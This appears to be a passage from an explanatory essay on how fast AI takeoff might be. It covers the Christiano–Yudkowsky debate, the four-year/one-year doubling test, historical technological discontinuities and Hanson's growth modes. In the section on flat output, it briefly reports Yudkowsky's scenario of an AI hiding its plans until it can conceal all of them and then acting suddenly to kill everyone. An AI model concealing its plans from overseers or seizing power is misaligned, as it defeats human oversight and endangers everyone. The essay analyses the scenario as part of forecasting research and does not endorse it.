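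A simple hyperbola passes this test easily. By the rule for successive doublings, the doubling just before a one-year doubling takes 2^B years, which is about 1.5 years if B is 0.55 and two years if B is 1. It would take longer than four years only if B were above 2, and the historical estimates are all well below that. Anyone who expects growth to return to the old curve should therefore expect it to pass the test.

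A takeoff that meets Christiano's definition of slow could still be alarmingly quick. In his sketch, a five-year doubling of world output ends in 2040 and a one-year doubling ends in 2043.

In late 2021 Christiano put the chance that takeoff would fail the test at about 30%, and the chance of the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky expects at 10–20%. So he considers a sharp takeoff the less likely outcome, which is a much weaker claim than saying the historical curve rules it out.

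He had intended the threshold to mark a change sharper than any in economic history. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked this by applying the same four-to-one ratio to slower periods of growth, and found two apparent exceptions. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, probably without any earlier doubling in as little as 24,000 years. The paper found no such exception in the industrial revolution.

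Christiano accepted that he had been wrong to say there was no precedent, but he doubted the numbers and expected later revisions to make the jumps less sharp. The failure between 4000 and 3000 BCE does depend on which data are used. It disappears in Deevey's population series, where most of the early growth came before 4000 BCE. But that timing makes the arrival of farming look even more abrupt. The start of farming is therefore a plausible precedent for failing the test, though the data are very poor.

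### Finding a smooth curve afterwards

Yudkowsky's first complaint is that almost any development looks continuous on some measure if you choose the measure afterwards. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was a pile of uranium and graphite that could almost sustain one. That continuity would not have helped anyone predict what the finished reactor could do.

To illustrate the problem, Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in only a minor paper, but going from 66 to 200 transforms society. Language models are a real example. Their error at predicting text fell fairly steadily from one GPT model to the next, but, as the writer Gwern pointed out, nobody could have used that trend to predict when the models would become useful.

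Christiano responded by proposing to choose the measures in advance. He offered to forecast AI revenue, the jobs AI does and its scores on existing benchmarks, and invited Yudkowsky to suggest better measures.

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried this approach on the board game Go. Yudkowsky suspected that measuring progress in handicap stones was a choice made with hindsight. Christiano replied that his trend came from a 2014 graph, made before DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players. But as he worked through the figures, he raised his estimate of how far AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, was ahead of the trend from about five years to about ten. He attributed this lead to how little anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind did.

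Choosing the measure beforehand answers the objection that it was picked with hindsight, and for Go this approach revealed a large jump. It does not address Yudkowsky's other concern, that even an accurate forecast of revenue or benchmark scores may not show when AI will become dangerous.

### Could output stay flat until the end?

Yudkowsky expects world output to stay near its trend until AI no longer needs the human economy. In his main scenario, growth remains around 5% a year and then everyone dies within seconds, so the economy never has a year of visibly explosive growth.

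Part of his reason is regulation. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would add almost nothing to output. A company might have the technology for a true self-driving car years before regulators approve it. World output is also the sum of many activities that depend on one another, so a huge improvement in one barely raises the total. And an AI would have good reason to wait if it could hide only 95% of its plans, but might act once it could hide all of them.

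Christiano thinks this overstates how much governments can block. Factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computers all leave room for improvement, and he finds it improbable that every country would refuse to build them. But he thinks a sharp takeoff is very likely if people are unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research and one day that changes.

This objection weakens the doubling test more than it weakens Christiano's view of technology. AI systems could improve smoothly in laboratories while economic output hardly moved, and takeoff would then fail the test without any jump in the underlying technology. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues on similar grounds that people could lose the chance to influence what AI does before growth accelerates. Even if companies will exploit each partial gain, concluding that the economy will visibly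 accelerate requires assuming that those gains spread quickly.

Yudkowsky and Christiano did agree on one possible sign of gradual change. If world output grew by 10% in a year, clearly because of AI and not a recovery from a slump, Yudkowsky would accept that events were starting to follow Christiano's account. Christiano thought such a year very likely before any catastrophe.

### Apes and humans

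Yudkowsky's most frequent example is human evolution. Chimpanzees share most of our brain design but have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. If intelligence works like that, an AI with 95% of the necessary components could be nearly useless, and a small addition could make it overwhelmingly powerful.

Alexander roughly estimates how long AI might take to go from chimpanzee level to human level. Humans and chimpanzees diverged about seven million years ago, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. AI research began in the mid-1950s, so the same share of its history is about one year. He calls the comparison forced, but a transition that fast would probably fail the doubling test.

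Christiano replies that evolution favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced, and being better at technology did little to help them do either. A simple change might have made them much more capable, but there was little selection for it. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems and will look for such changes early. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years before its managers think of opening a sales department. Sales then soar, but only because the managers had overlooked something obvious.

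This is a good explanation of why the jump occurred, but Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from it. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a modest number of genetic changes produced a brain that could eventually build spacecraft. So some small changes in design bring very general abilities, and AI researchers might find one.

Christiano expects developers to find a general design while their systems are still weak, because they will accept a slower or more expensive design in exchange for generality. Yudkowsky agrees that this is very plausible but denies that it guarantees a long interval before much stronger systems appear, because somebody could soon run the same design on a hundred times as much hardware.

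Human evolution seems to be good evidence that a large jump in ability is possible, but poor evidence of how likely one is. It is a single case, and natural selection did not optimize for what AI companies are optimizing for.

### The chain reaction

Christiano also argues that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky responds with the analogy of a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the reaction grows or dies out depending on whether the multiplication factor is above or below one.

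Suppose a reactor starts with a million neutrons. If each generation is 0.999 times as large as the last, about 45 neutrons are left after 10,000 generations. If each is 1.001 times as large, there are about 22 billion. Here, a difference of about 0.2 percent in the multiplication factor determines whether the reaction dies out or runs away.

But growth can be slow even above a threshold of this kind. Just above it, each generation is only 0.1% larger than the last. A reactor can still run away in seconds because a neutron generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If one round of AI improvement takes months, a system barely above the threshold would improve very slowly.

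Christiano rejects the threshold and told Yudkowsky he would love to bet against it. As Alexander explains the objection, the loop is already running, because people have used their inventions to invent more for thousands of years. AI coding tools add to that loop before AI can do research alone. Christiano expects the human contribution to be modest by the time humans drop out of the process, so little should change when they do.

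The historical record helps Christiano most here. If the human economy has long been a self-reinforcing process, AI joins a process that is already past the threshold for self-sustaining growth. Yudkowsky can still reply that an AI improving itself without human help is a separate process, which might go very quickly from being very bad at improving itself to sustaining its own growth.

### Would AI come from a crowded field?

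The claim that competitors will use up each partial gain holds only if they are looking in the right place, which Yudkowsky doubts. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane while most spending on transport went elsewhere, and general spending on software did not produce a rival to AlphaGo. A trillion dollars could go into AI and a small team could still find the crucial method in an area that others had neglected.

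In a later debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that his view depends on major applications not coming from clever ideas in uncrowded areas. He expects AI with world-changing effects to come from research that attracts far more work than language models did in 2021. A major application that did come from such an idea would count seriously against his view.

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed a small test case, EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little play. It seemed to need about a quarter as much experience as an earlier DeepMind system. Yudkowsky thought a jump like that at the frontier of AI might refute Christiano's view. Christiano guessed that the method had improved fourfold, twofold and fourfold in successive years, and pointed out that few people were working on the problem. He would have been much more surprised if the same paper had made robots work,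 because large, well-funded teams were already trying to do that.

That position is consistent, but it makes the claim harder to test, because after almost any jump someone can define the field narrowly enough to call it uncrowded. Christiano's prediction avoids this problem only if people agree beforehand which fields count as crowded.

He treats nuclear weapons as the closest thing to a real exception, but notes that the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop, and that the country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. Yudkowsky suspects that someone with enough ingenuity could make the atomic bomb look like business as usual too.

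Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague, raised a more basic doubt in another conversation published by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He argued that whether an algorithm using little compute can reason as well as a human scientist is a fact about the physical world, and that the modest impact of most past inventions does not determine it. He is right, but past inventions are still evidence about how often researchers find something so powerful without first finding a weaker version.

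### How the forecasts have fared

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on, because both expected fairly steady progress in the near term. After the debate, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Christiano's version of takeoff a 69% chance, down about four points.

By late 2026 the doubling test was unresolved. World output had not doubled in four years or in one, and growth was close to its usual rate. A ten-year doubling starting in 2025, the earliest date in Christiano's sketch, would require average growth of about 7%. Ordinary growth is therefore evidence against the earliest version of his forecast, but only weak evidence against his general claim, because his possible starting dates span half a century. It is also little evidence for Yudkowsky's view, which allows for ordinary growth until a sudden jump.

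The results of their smaller predictions are mixed. Christiano expected investment in AI to climb steeply, while Yudkowsky doubted that regulators would leave enough profit to attract that much investment. Spending on AI has since reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which favours Christiano. But he also predicted that competitors would reduce Nvidia's large markup on AI chips, and the company's profit margins rose over the next few years. This error matters because his argument relies on competition to close gaps quickly.

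Yudkowsky predicted progress in mathematics better than Christiano did. The one bet they eventually agreed on was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Yudkowsky thought a little more likely than Christiano did. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Christiano was also too cautious in expecting theorem-proving AI to remain below human level for at least five years.

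These results show that Christiano underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. They are weaker evidence against continuity, since rapid progress can still be continuous, and the two men's odds on the Olympiad were not far apart.

### Does the argument need the historical curve?

Even if the long-run record is no guide to the future, Christiano could still argue that weaker AI will come first and that companies will use it. The record might be no guide because the early figures are too poor, or because the old feedback loop broke when people began having fewer children. Neither problem would affect his timing estimates, which he bases on recent progress in hardware and software.

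He would lose his main historical reason for expecting explosive growth. Someone who looked only at the last century would predict growth of 2% or 3% a year indefinitely, and would need a separate argument that AI can replace human researchers. He would also lose some support for the idea that AI is joining a loop already running.

The claim about weaker versions implies an order of events but not how much time separates them, and the curve cannot show this either. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that steady progress in AI could fail the doubling test, and a reply to it gives a simple way to tell when that would happen.

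Suppose total output is human output, fixed at 1, plus AI output, which triples every year. The total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, AI output rises from 1/81 to 1, and the total grows by 98%. A little ordinary human growth would make that a full doubling, so the takeoff would pass the test of having a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling.

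If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is 0.5 and takes the total from 1.5 to 3. In the four years before that, the total grew by only about 50%, or about 70% if human output also grew at its ordinary 3% a year. Takeoff fails the test, even though AI output followed a smooth exponential curve throughout.

The result therefore depends on how fast AI's contribution is growing when it begins to rival the human one. Christiano guesses that AI's impact will double in about a year at that stage, which would pass comfortably. Ten thousand years of output figures provide almost no evidence about that doubling time.

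Without the claim about weaker versions, the curve would support Christiano even less. Yudkowsky agrees that world output tends to stay on trend, and he expects it to do so until an AI leaves the human economy behind. Both would predict a smooth historical record, so that record gives little reason to prefer one view over the other.

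## How often have individual technologies jumped ahead of their trend?

Jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress are uncommon, but more common than a believer in smooth trends might expect. AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends, mostly chosen because they looked abrupt, and found at least one clear jump of that size in 12. It also found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15.

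### Measuring a jump in years

Katja Grace and colleagues looked for older technologies that had improved abruptly, to help estimate how likely AI was to do the same. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) explains the method. They searched for promising cases and asked other people for suggestions, offering $50 to $500 for strong examples, according to Discover Magazine. For each case, they then looked for a measurable quantity with a historical record, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day.

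They measured a level jump by how many years early it arrived. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, which is a jump of 95 years. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend regular enough for the new figure to be a clear departure from it.

They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of which exceeded a hundred years. Only 20 of the 88 were robust, and 14 of those exceeded a hundred years. Ten events account for all 14, since one event can cause jumps in several measures.

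| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
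| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

### What the large jumps have in common

Four of the ten events involve crossing the Atlantic, which a technology can't do at all until it has enough range. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) uses flight as an example. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By the time aircraft could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed, they were about four times as fast as a liner, so sixteen years of improvement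 entered the record for crossing speed at once. By contrast, airspeed records between 1903 and 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years, a 19-year jump in 1956.

Other jumps happened because somebody paid for an unusual feature. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. It was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. Counting jumps that were not robust, trends in product features such as size averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for trends in all other measures. Perhaps jumps are more likely in features that few people are trying to maximise, though Grace lists this as a question still to test.

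The number and size of the jumps also depend on which curve one extends. British warships show eleven jumps in tonnage if one expects linear or exponential growth, and none if one expects hyperbolic growth. On the same hyperbola, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, rather than 400. But that hyperbola was useless for predicting later ships, because it reached infinity in the late 1860s, and apparently nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

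### Explosives and firearms

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. One measure of an explosive's power is the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the work of one kilogram of it. Chemical explosives went from roughly 0.5 to 2 on this scale in about a thousand years, doubling once every 500 years. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, measured about 4,500. That increase from 2 is about 11 doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old rate. Using more detailed data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and at more than 3,000 years under other ways of extending the trend.

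Physics explains most of the jump that nuclear weapons made. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, notes that nuclear reactions typically involve about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with almost nothing in between. She also argues that weak nuclear weapons were impossible, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. A reader objected that a badly made bomb can fizzle and release far less energy. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, adds that wartime secrecy and scarce materials led the Manhattan Project to go straight to a usable weapon, though a useless test device would probably have been easier to build first. This may have made the jump larger.

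Rough cost figures show no sudden gain in explosive power per dollar from nuclear weapons. In 2014 dollars, the first nine nuclear bombs cost about $111,000 for each ton of TNT they could replace, and an additional bomb cost about $16,800 per ton. TNT itself cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920, not counting the other parts of a conventional bomb.

Firearms improved more gradually. Early breech-loading rifles, which soldiers loaded from the back instead of down the barrel, fired about six rounds a minute, but well-trained British soldiers were already firing muskets about four times a minute. Both figures come from AI Impacts' *Effects of breech loading rifles on historic trends in firearm progress* (2020), a brief investigation.

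In *Discovering a Regularity*, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019) combined projectile speed, range, projectile weight and rate of fire into one score for each of more than 120 infantry weapons, from medieval bows to modern assault rifles. They fitted the scores with a smooth curve whose growth rate rises steadily, from about 1.1% a year in 1500 to 2.3% in 1800 and 3% in 2000. This growth is superexponential, but has no finite-time singularity.

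The smoothness is partly built in, because Kott and his co-authors chose the weights in the score to fit the curve as closely as possible. They also tried two exponentials with a break in 1832, around the time of several important inventions in firearms. The broken version fitted slightly better, even after a penalty for extra parameters. They preferred the smooth curve, partly because it forecast better from earlier data. But two of their three forecasting tests started in 1800, before anyone could have known about the break, so the tests favoured the smooth curve. Even eight centuries of fairly good data on one kind of product are not enough to tell whether its progress followed one curve or two.

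### Changes in the rate of progress

Rate jumps matter more than level jumps to the debate about growth modes, because a faster rate keeps adding to the total. Grace found at least one fairly sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, such a change coincided with a level jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

Some of the changes in the rate of progress were large. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Annual gains in airspeed records rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour. Land speed records accelerated even more when jet-powered cars arrived, from gains of 1.8 miles per hour a year to 164, yet measured against a single straight line through all the records, none jumped ahead by more than ten years' progress. Book production in Western Europe doubled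 every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it.

Korzekwa finds a similar pattern over longer periods. The speed of crossing the Atlantic doubled in about 300 years under sail and in about 50 under steam, and aircraft then doubled it twice in less than 40. This resembles Hanson's growth modes, since each method can improve smoothly while the overall record abruptly starts to improve faster when a faster-improving method overtakes the old one. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds separately could have predicted the jump that intercontinental missiles caused.

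A new method doesn't always change a technology's rate of improvement. Computer hardware kept improving smoothly through major changes in the underlying technology. Telecommunications performance doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years afterwards, which could indicate a break, but Korzekwa notes that a single accelerating curve also fits the whole record of more than 150 years.

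### Steady trends and hidden S-curves

Progress looks much smoother in databases of ordinary products. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) covers the unit costs of 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors, over periods of 10 to 39 years. It repeatedly takes a past date, fits several formulas to the data before it, and checks their forecasts against later costs.

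Two formulas forecast costs well. A general version of Moore's law has costs falling by a constant percentage each year, while Wright's law has them falling by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law was slightly better, but the two gave similar forecasts because production usually grew exponentially.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat each technology's cost as a random walk around a steady rate of decline, so that a good or bad year permanently shifts the path. They found several clear breaks in their data, but the breaks were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. Their sample favours steady improvement because they started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant progress, including crude oil and nuclear electricity.

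Neither database could easily contain a jump like the one in 1919. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if its unit stayed the same and it had at least ten years of data without a gap. Liners and aircraft would have been two separate series, each perhaps quite smooth, and neither would have included the switch from one to the other. The databases could therefore show steady progress within each technology even if switching between technologies caused abrupt jumps.

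Researchers also disagree about whether the steady trends are parts of S-curves. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites many studies to support the view that every technology improves at a constant yearly rate in the long run. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) cites work that found S-curves in 56 groups of technologies. Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Several of the S-curve studies track adoption or patents. Adoption has to level off once everyone who wants a product has it, but the cost of making one unit has no such limit.

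*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) critically describes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that each technology eventually reaches a plateau while technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Kurzweil uses computer chips as his model, but even their progress has not been perfectly steady. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that the number of components on a chip doubled every year at first and every two years later.

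The cost of wind power may level off even though turbines have steadily become cheaper. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) separate the cost of the main equipment from the other costs of building a solar or wind farm. For solar power, both have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of a wind farm have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind electricity to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour and solar to keep falling, to about $8 in 2050.

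### How far the cases apply to AI

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the default chance of a large jump in AI quite low, because jumps of more than ten years seem rare on measures that people care about. It finds the arguments for treating AI as an exception unconvincing, though not decisively so. But AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps at the time. By 2020 it had counted 63 events that produced jumps, and Grace wrote that they were more common than she had thought.

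The share of trends with a large robust jump, 32%, is at best an upper limit on the base rate for technology in general, because the researchers looked for abrupt cases. The average of one such jump per trend per thousand years is too low, because some trends include millennia in which little happened. Nine of the ten events took place between 1858 and 1987.

Measuring jumps in years also makes them harder to find in a fast-moving field. Fat Man was more than 2,000 times as powerful per kilogram as the best chemical explosive. In a field where performance doubles every year, an equally large jump would count as only about 11 years of progress. The rarity of hundred-year jumps is therefore weak evidence against AI suddenly becoming a thousand times better at something.

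Korzekwa finds that the first versions of technologies are almost always terrible, which fits Christiano's claim that weak AI will come before strong AI. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic, for example, was slower than a fast sailing ship. But a poor first version can still be a huge jump on one measure. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed within weeks, and a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. For a short message, it was still two thousand years ahead of the trend. Korzekwa thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the patterns he proposes is mostly wrong.

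Low investment may explain some of the jumps. Replacing the first transatlantic telegraph cable took eight years, mostly because its backers struggled to raise money. Aviation was a small field before the First World War, and the first nonstop transatlantic flight, in 1919, used a modified bomber and won a newspaper's cash prize. AI is now so heavily funded that companies are less likely to leave cheap improvements untried, and nobody could suddenly multiply their spending by a thousand.

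Heavy investment did not prevent jumps that came from new physics or from crossing a threshold. The Manhattan Project was hugely expensive, and shipping companies had competed for decades to build faster liners before aircraft overtook them. If AI has to pass a similar threshold before it is useful, such as finishing a research project without human help, its abilities could improve smoothly for years and still have a sudden effect.

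## When does a rise in the growth rate count as a break?

People who expect the same growth path from AI can still disagree about whether it contains a break. Growth could rise from 3% a year to nearly 100% without a sudden jump in output or the growth rate, and still end in what Hanson would call a new growth mode. In practice, much depends on how quickly the change happens and where people can see it first.

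### Continuous but fast

Sammy Martin's *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020) defines fast and discontinuous takeoffs separately. A takeoff is fast if AI capability follows any very steep curve, such as a hyperbola. It is discontinuous only if it switches to a new growth mode, which would appear as a sudden step in capability (a level jump) or in its rate of improvement (a rate jump). A hyperbola has neither, so Martin calls such trends "continuous, but fast".

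Martin admits that someone could call the same economic history discontinuous, because the industrial revolution seems sudden on a scale of millennia. "Continuous" here just means that growth follows one trend.

That makes it hard to classify a return to the old curve. World output left the curve in the 1960s, when the scale exponent fell from positive to about zero. If AI brought back hyperbolic growth, the exponent would have to rise again, which would be another change in the growth law. Whether that counts as the trend resuming or breaking depends on whether one regards the last sixty years as an interruption or as the trend itself.

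Martin lists Hanson alongside Christiano among those who expect fast but continuous progress, yet Hanson forecasts a new growth mode, which is discontinuous by Martin's own definition. Martin is probably using "continuous" in a different sense here, to mean that no single AI project suddenly leaves the rest of the world behind. Hanson doubts that one will, but his growth modes describe the whole world economy.

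### Hanson's next growth mode

Hanson forecasts the next mode by assuming it will resemble the earlier ones. In the fit he prefers, the doubling time halved between 7.2 and 7.9 times at each transition, counting the growth of animal brains as the mode before hunting. In May 2000, he calculated that halving the industrial mode's doubling time of 6.3 years the same number of times would give an economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the December version, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

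Hanson's forecast depends heavily on which fit he uses. The same method applied to his four added terms gives possible doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. A four-year doubling time would be extraordinary, but far slower than doubling every two weeks. The forecast's starting point, a six-year doubling time, is also doubtful because world output has not come close to doubling that fast. Starting from the present doubling time of about 22 years, Hanson's preferred ratios give a new doubling time of five to eight weeks.

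*Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), his article in IEEE Spectrum, gives a looser forecast that growth would become 60 to 250 times as fast, so an economy that doubles in 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. The arithmetic is slightly off, because dividing 15 years by those numbers gives three weeks to three months. A week to a month roughly fits the older six-year doubling time.

Hanson is less sure about when the next mode would begin. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, the world is overdue for another, since by his count output has doubled ten times under industry, more than under hunting or farming. A comparison with animal brains, which doubled 16 times, gives a date of around 2075. When he refitted his preferred model using only data up to 1900, the industrial doubling time barely changed, but the date when industry became the larger mode moved from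 2020 to about 2060.

Even a smooth version of this transition would be very quick. If the new mode took over as gradually as industry did, the economy would, according to Hanson, be doubling annually within three years of a noticeable departure from normal growth. Two years after that, it might have grown a millionfold. If the doubling time falls from 15 years to 2.3 weeks, his formula gives output growth of only about 47% in the four years before the first one-year doubling. The transition therefore fails the doubling test, although the formula contains no sudden step.

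Hanson thinks only something that affects the whole economy could cause such a change. Manufacturing is less than a tenth of American output, so making factories vastly better would not be enough. Human labour is a better candidate, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. The post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* explains the mechanism. Factories can double the stock of physical capital in a few weeks or months, but extra machines are of little use without extra workers, who take much longer to grow up. If factories could also make substitutes for nearly all workers, the economy might double every month or so.

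 Economists call this an AK model:

Y = A·K

where K is capital, now including the artificial workers, and A is how much each unit of capital produces. If the economy reinvests a constant share of output, it grows at a constant rate. The result is therefore exponential growth with a very short doubling time, as in a growth mode, and not a hyperbola.

Hanson also explains how steady improvement in machines could abruptly raise the economy's growth rate. He imagines tasks as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea that floods the tasks machines do best. If many jobs require about the same level of ability, they form a plateau, and a small further improvement lets machines do all of them.

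### The bends in Bostrom's diagram

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), describes the book's diagram of AI takeoff. The curve passes human level and then reaches a "crossover", where the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Later the system matches the whole of civilisation. Martin sees two rate jumps in the diagram, one around human level and one at the crossover, but not necessarily a level jump.

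Bostrom's reasoning uses a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects effort to rise after the system reaches human level because success attracts investment, and to rise faster after the crossover because the AI's own contribution grows with its ability.

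Neither point has to produce a bend in the growth curve. In the guide's example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their time searching, they save 0.05% of their working time, so Google's next improvements come only about 0.05% faster. This feedback becomes strong only when Google's products do most of its employees' work, and it could strengthen gradually until then.

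Bostrom also suggests that an AI at human level could improve quickly by reading the internet or by running on much more hardware. A participant in the guide's discussion replies that developers would probably have already used both on weaker systems. Companies did this with language models, using huge amounts of online text and hardware to train them while they were still far below human level at most work.

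Martin's model turns the disagreement into one adjustable number. It assumes that a constant outside effort, c, makes intelligence, I, grow exponentially, and that the AI can add some of its own intelligence to that effort:

growth rate of I = c + s·f·I

Here s is the strength of self-improvement, and f is the fraction of its intelligence that the AI can usefully apply to improving itself. In Bostrom's version, f switches from zero to one at a threshold. In Martin's, it rises along an S-curve:

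f = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(I − I*)))

where I* is the level associated with human-level general AI, and d controls how sudden the change is. An infinite d gives Bostrom's switch.

Suppose c is 1, s is 5 and the threshold is 3. With a sudden switch, the growth rate jumps from 1 to 16 when I reaches 3. The law of growth also changes, from exponential before the threshold to close to hyperbolic after it, with a scale exponent approaching one. With a smaller d, the law changes by the same amount, but gradually. If f were one from the start, growth would accelerate smoothly through the crossover.

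Using those values, and scaling the results so that an ordinary doubling takes 23 years, Martin got doublings of 9 years, 4 years and about 1 year in a continuous scenario. In the discontinuous scenario, the doubling time stayed at 23 years and then dropped abruptly to about a year. Only the continuous scenario therefore passes the doubling test.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Martin found the values on the second attempt and called the scaling to the real economy irresponsible. The model also assumes that intelligence becomes easier to improve as it rises, whereas Bloom and colleagues found that ideas get harder to find. But it does distinguish how suddenly self-improvement becomes possible from how fast takeoff is. Most of Martin's continuous scenarios still have a steep and fairly abrupt rise, and when s is only 0.1, takeoff is much slower even if self-improvement becomes possible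 almost at once.

### An economy with one fast-growing sector

The same rise in growth can count as a break under one meaning of the word and not under another. Suppose, for example, that an economy produces 100 units a year. AI accounts for 0.1 units of this, and its output doubles every year, while all other output grows by 3% a year.

| Year | AI output | All other output | Growth over the next year |
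|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 3.1% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 116 | 5.6% |
| 7 | 12.8 | 123 | 12% |
| 10 | 102 | 134 | 45% |
| 12 | 410 | 142 | 75% |
| 14 | 1,638 | 151 | 92% |

Output rises smoothly throughout, so its level never jumps. The growth rate doesn't jump instantaneously either. Total growth is 3% plus 97 percentage points multiplied by AI's share of the economy, and that share rises along an S-curve, taking 6.6 years to go from 10% to 90%.

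The path has no step by Martin's definition, so it counts as continuous. But the economy has moved from one steady growth rate to another about thirty times as high, and most of the change took less than a third of the old economy's 23-year doubling time. Hanson describes past changes of mode as taking much less than one old doubling time, so this looks like a new mode by his standard. Martin's definition treats a new growth mode and a step as the same thing, but this example has a new mode without a step.

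The law of growth changes for total output but not for the individual sectors, each of which follows the same exponential rule from beginning to end. Between years 5 and 7, total output grows by 14% while its growth rate more than doubles, which implies a scale exponent of about 6. Between years 12 and 14 the exponent is about 0.2, and it then approaches zero. No hyperbola with a fixed exponent describes that path.

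The path passes the doubling test. Output completes a four-year doubling shortly after year 10. It never quite doubles within a single year, because slower growth in the rest of the economy keeps total growth slightly below AI's 100%.

If AI output instead quadruples every year, total growth is 3.3% at the start, 7% in year 2, 19% in year 3, 58% in year 4 and 142% in year 5. Total output and its growth rate still change without jumps, and each sector follows the same law throughout. But this path fails the doubling test, as quadrupling AI output did in the earlier example.

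Under these assumptions, even a perfectly smooth path counts as a fast takeoff if the sector grows more than about 3.2-fold a year. The doubling test therefore mainly measures speed, although a large enough jump would also make an economy fail it.

Christiano describes a very similar case in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every one or two years. When it makes up 10% of the economy, it adds 5 percentage points to growth, and a year or two later it adds 10. To add 5 points at that size, it has to grow by 50% a year. It therefore doubles about every 1.7 years, more slowly than AI does in the first example.

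Christiano thinks past changes that look like breaks probably happened because a small group grew much faster than the world, which nobody noticed in the totals until the group was large. He considers the same pattern reasonably plausible for AI, but still unlikely to fail his doubling test. He and Hanson both think a fast sector could take over a slow economy, and they disagree mostly about how fast the new sector will be growing when it does.

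But the two sectors' outputs may not simply add together. AI might design medicines quickly but still need people to run trials and build factories. Hanson's formula for joining growth modes allows for such dependence. If AI depended on the rest of the economy as much as industry depended on farming in his preferred fit, its weight in total growth would take about 70 years to go from 10% to 90%, instead of 6.6. How abruptly growth changes therefore depends on both how quickly AI improves and how much it relies on the rest of the economy.

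### Is continuity a fact about the world?

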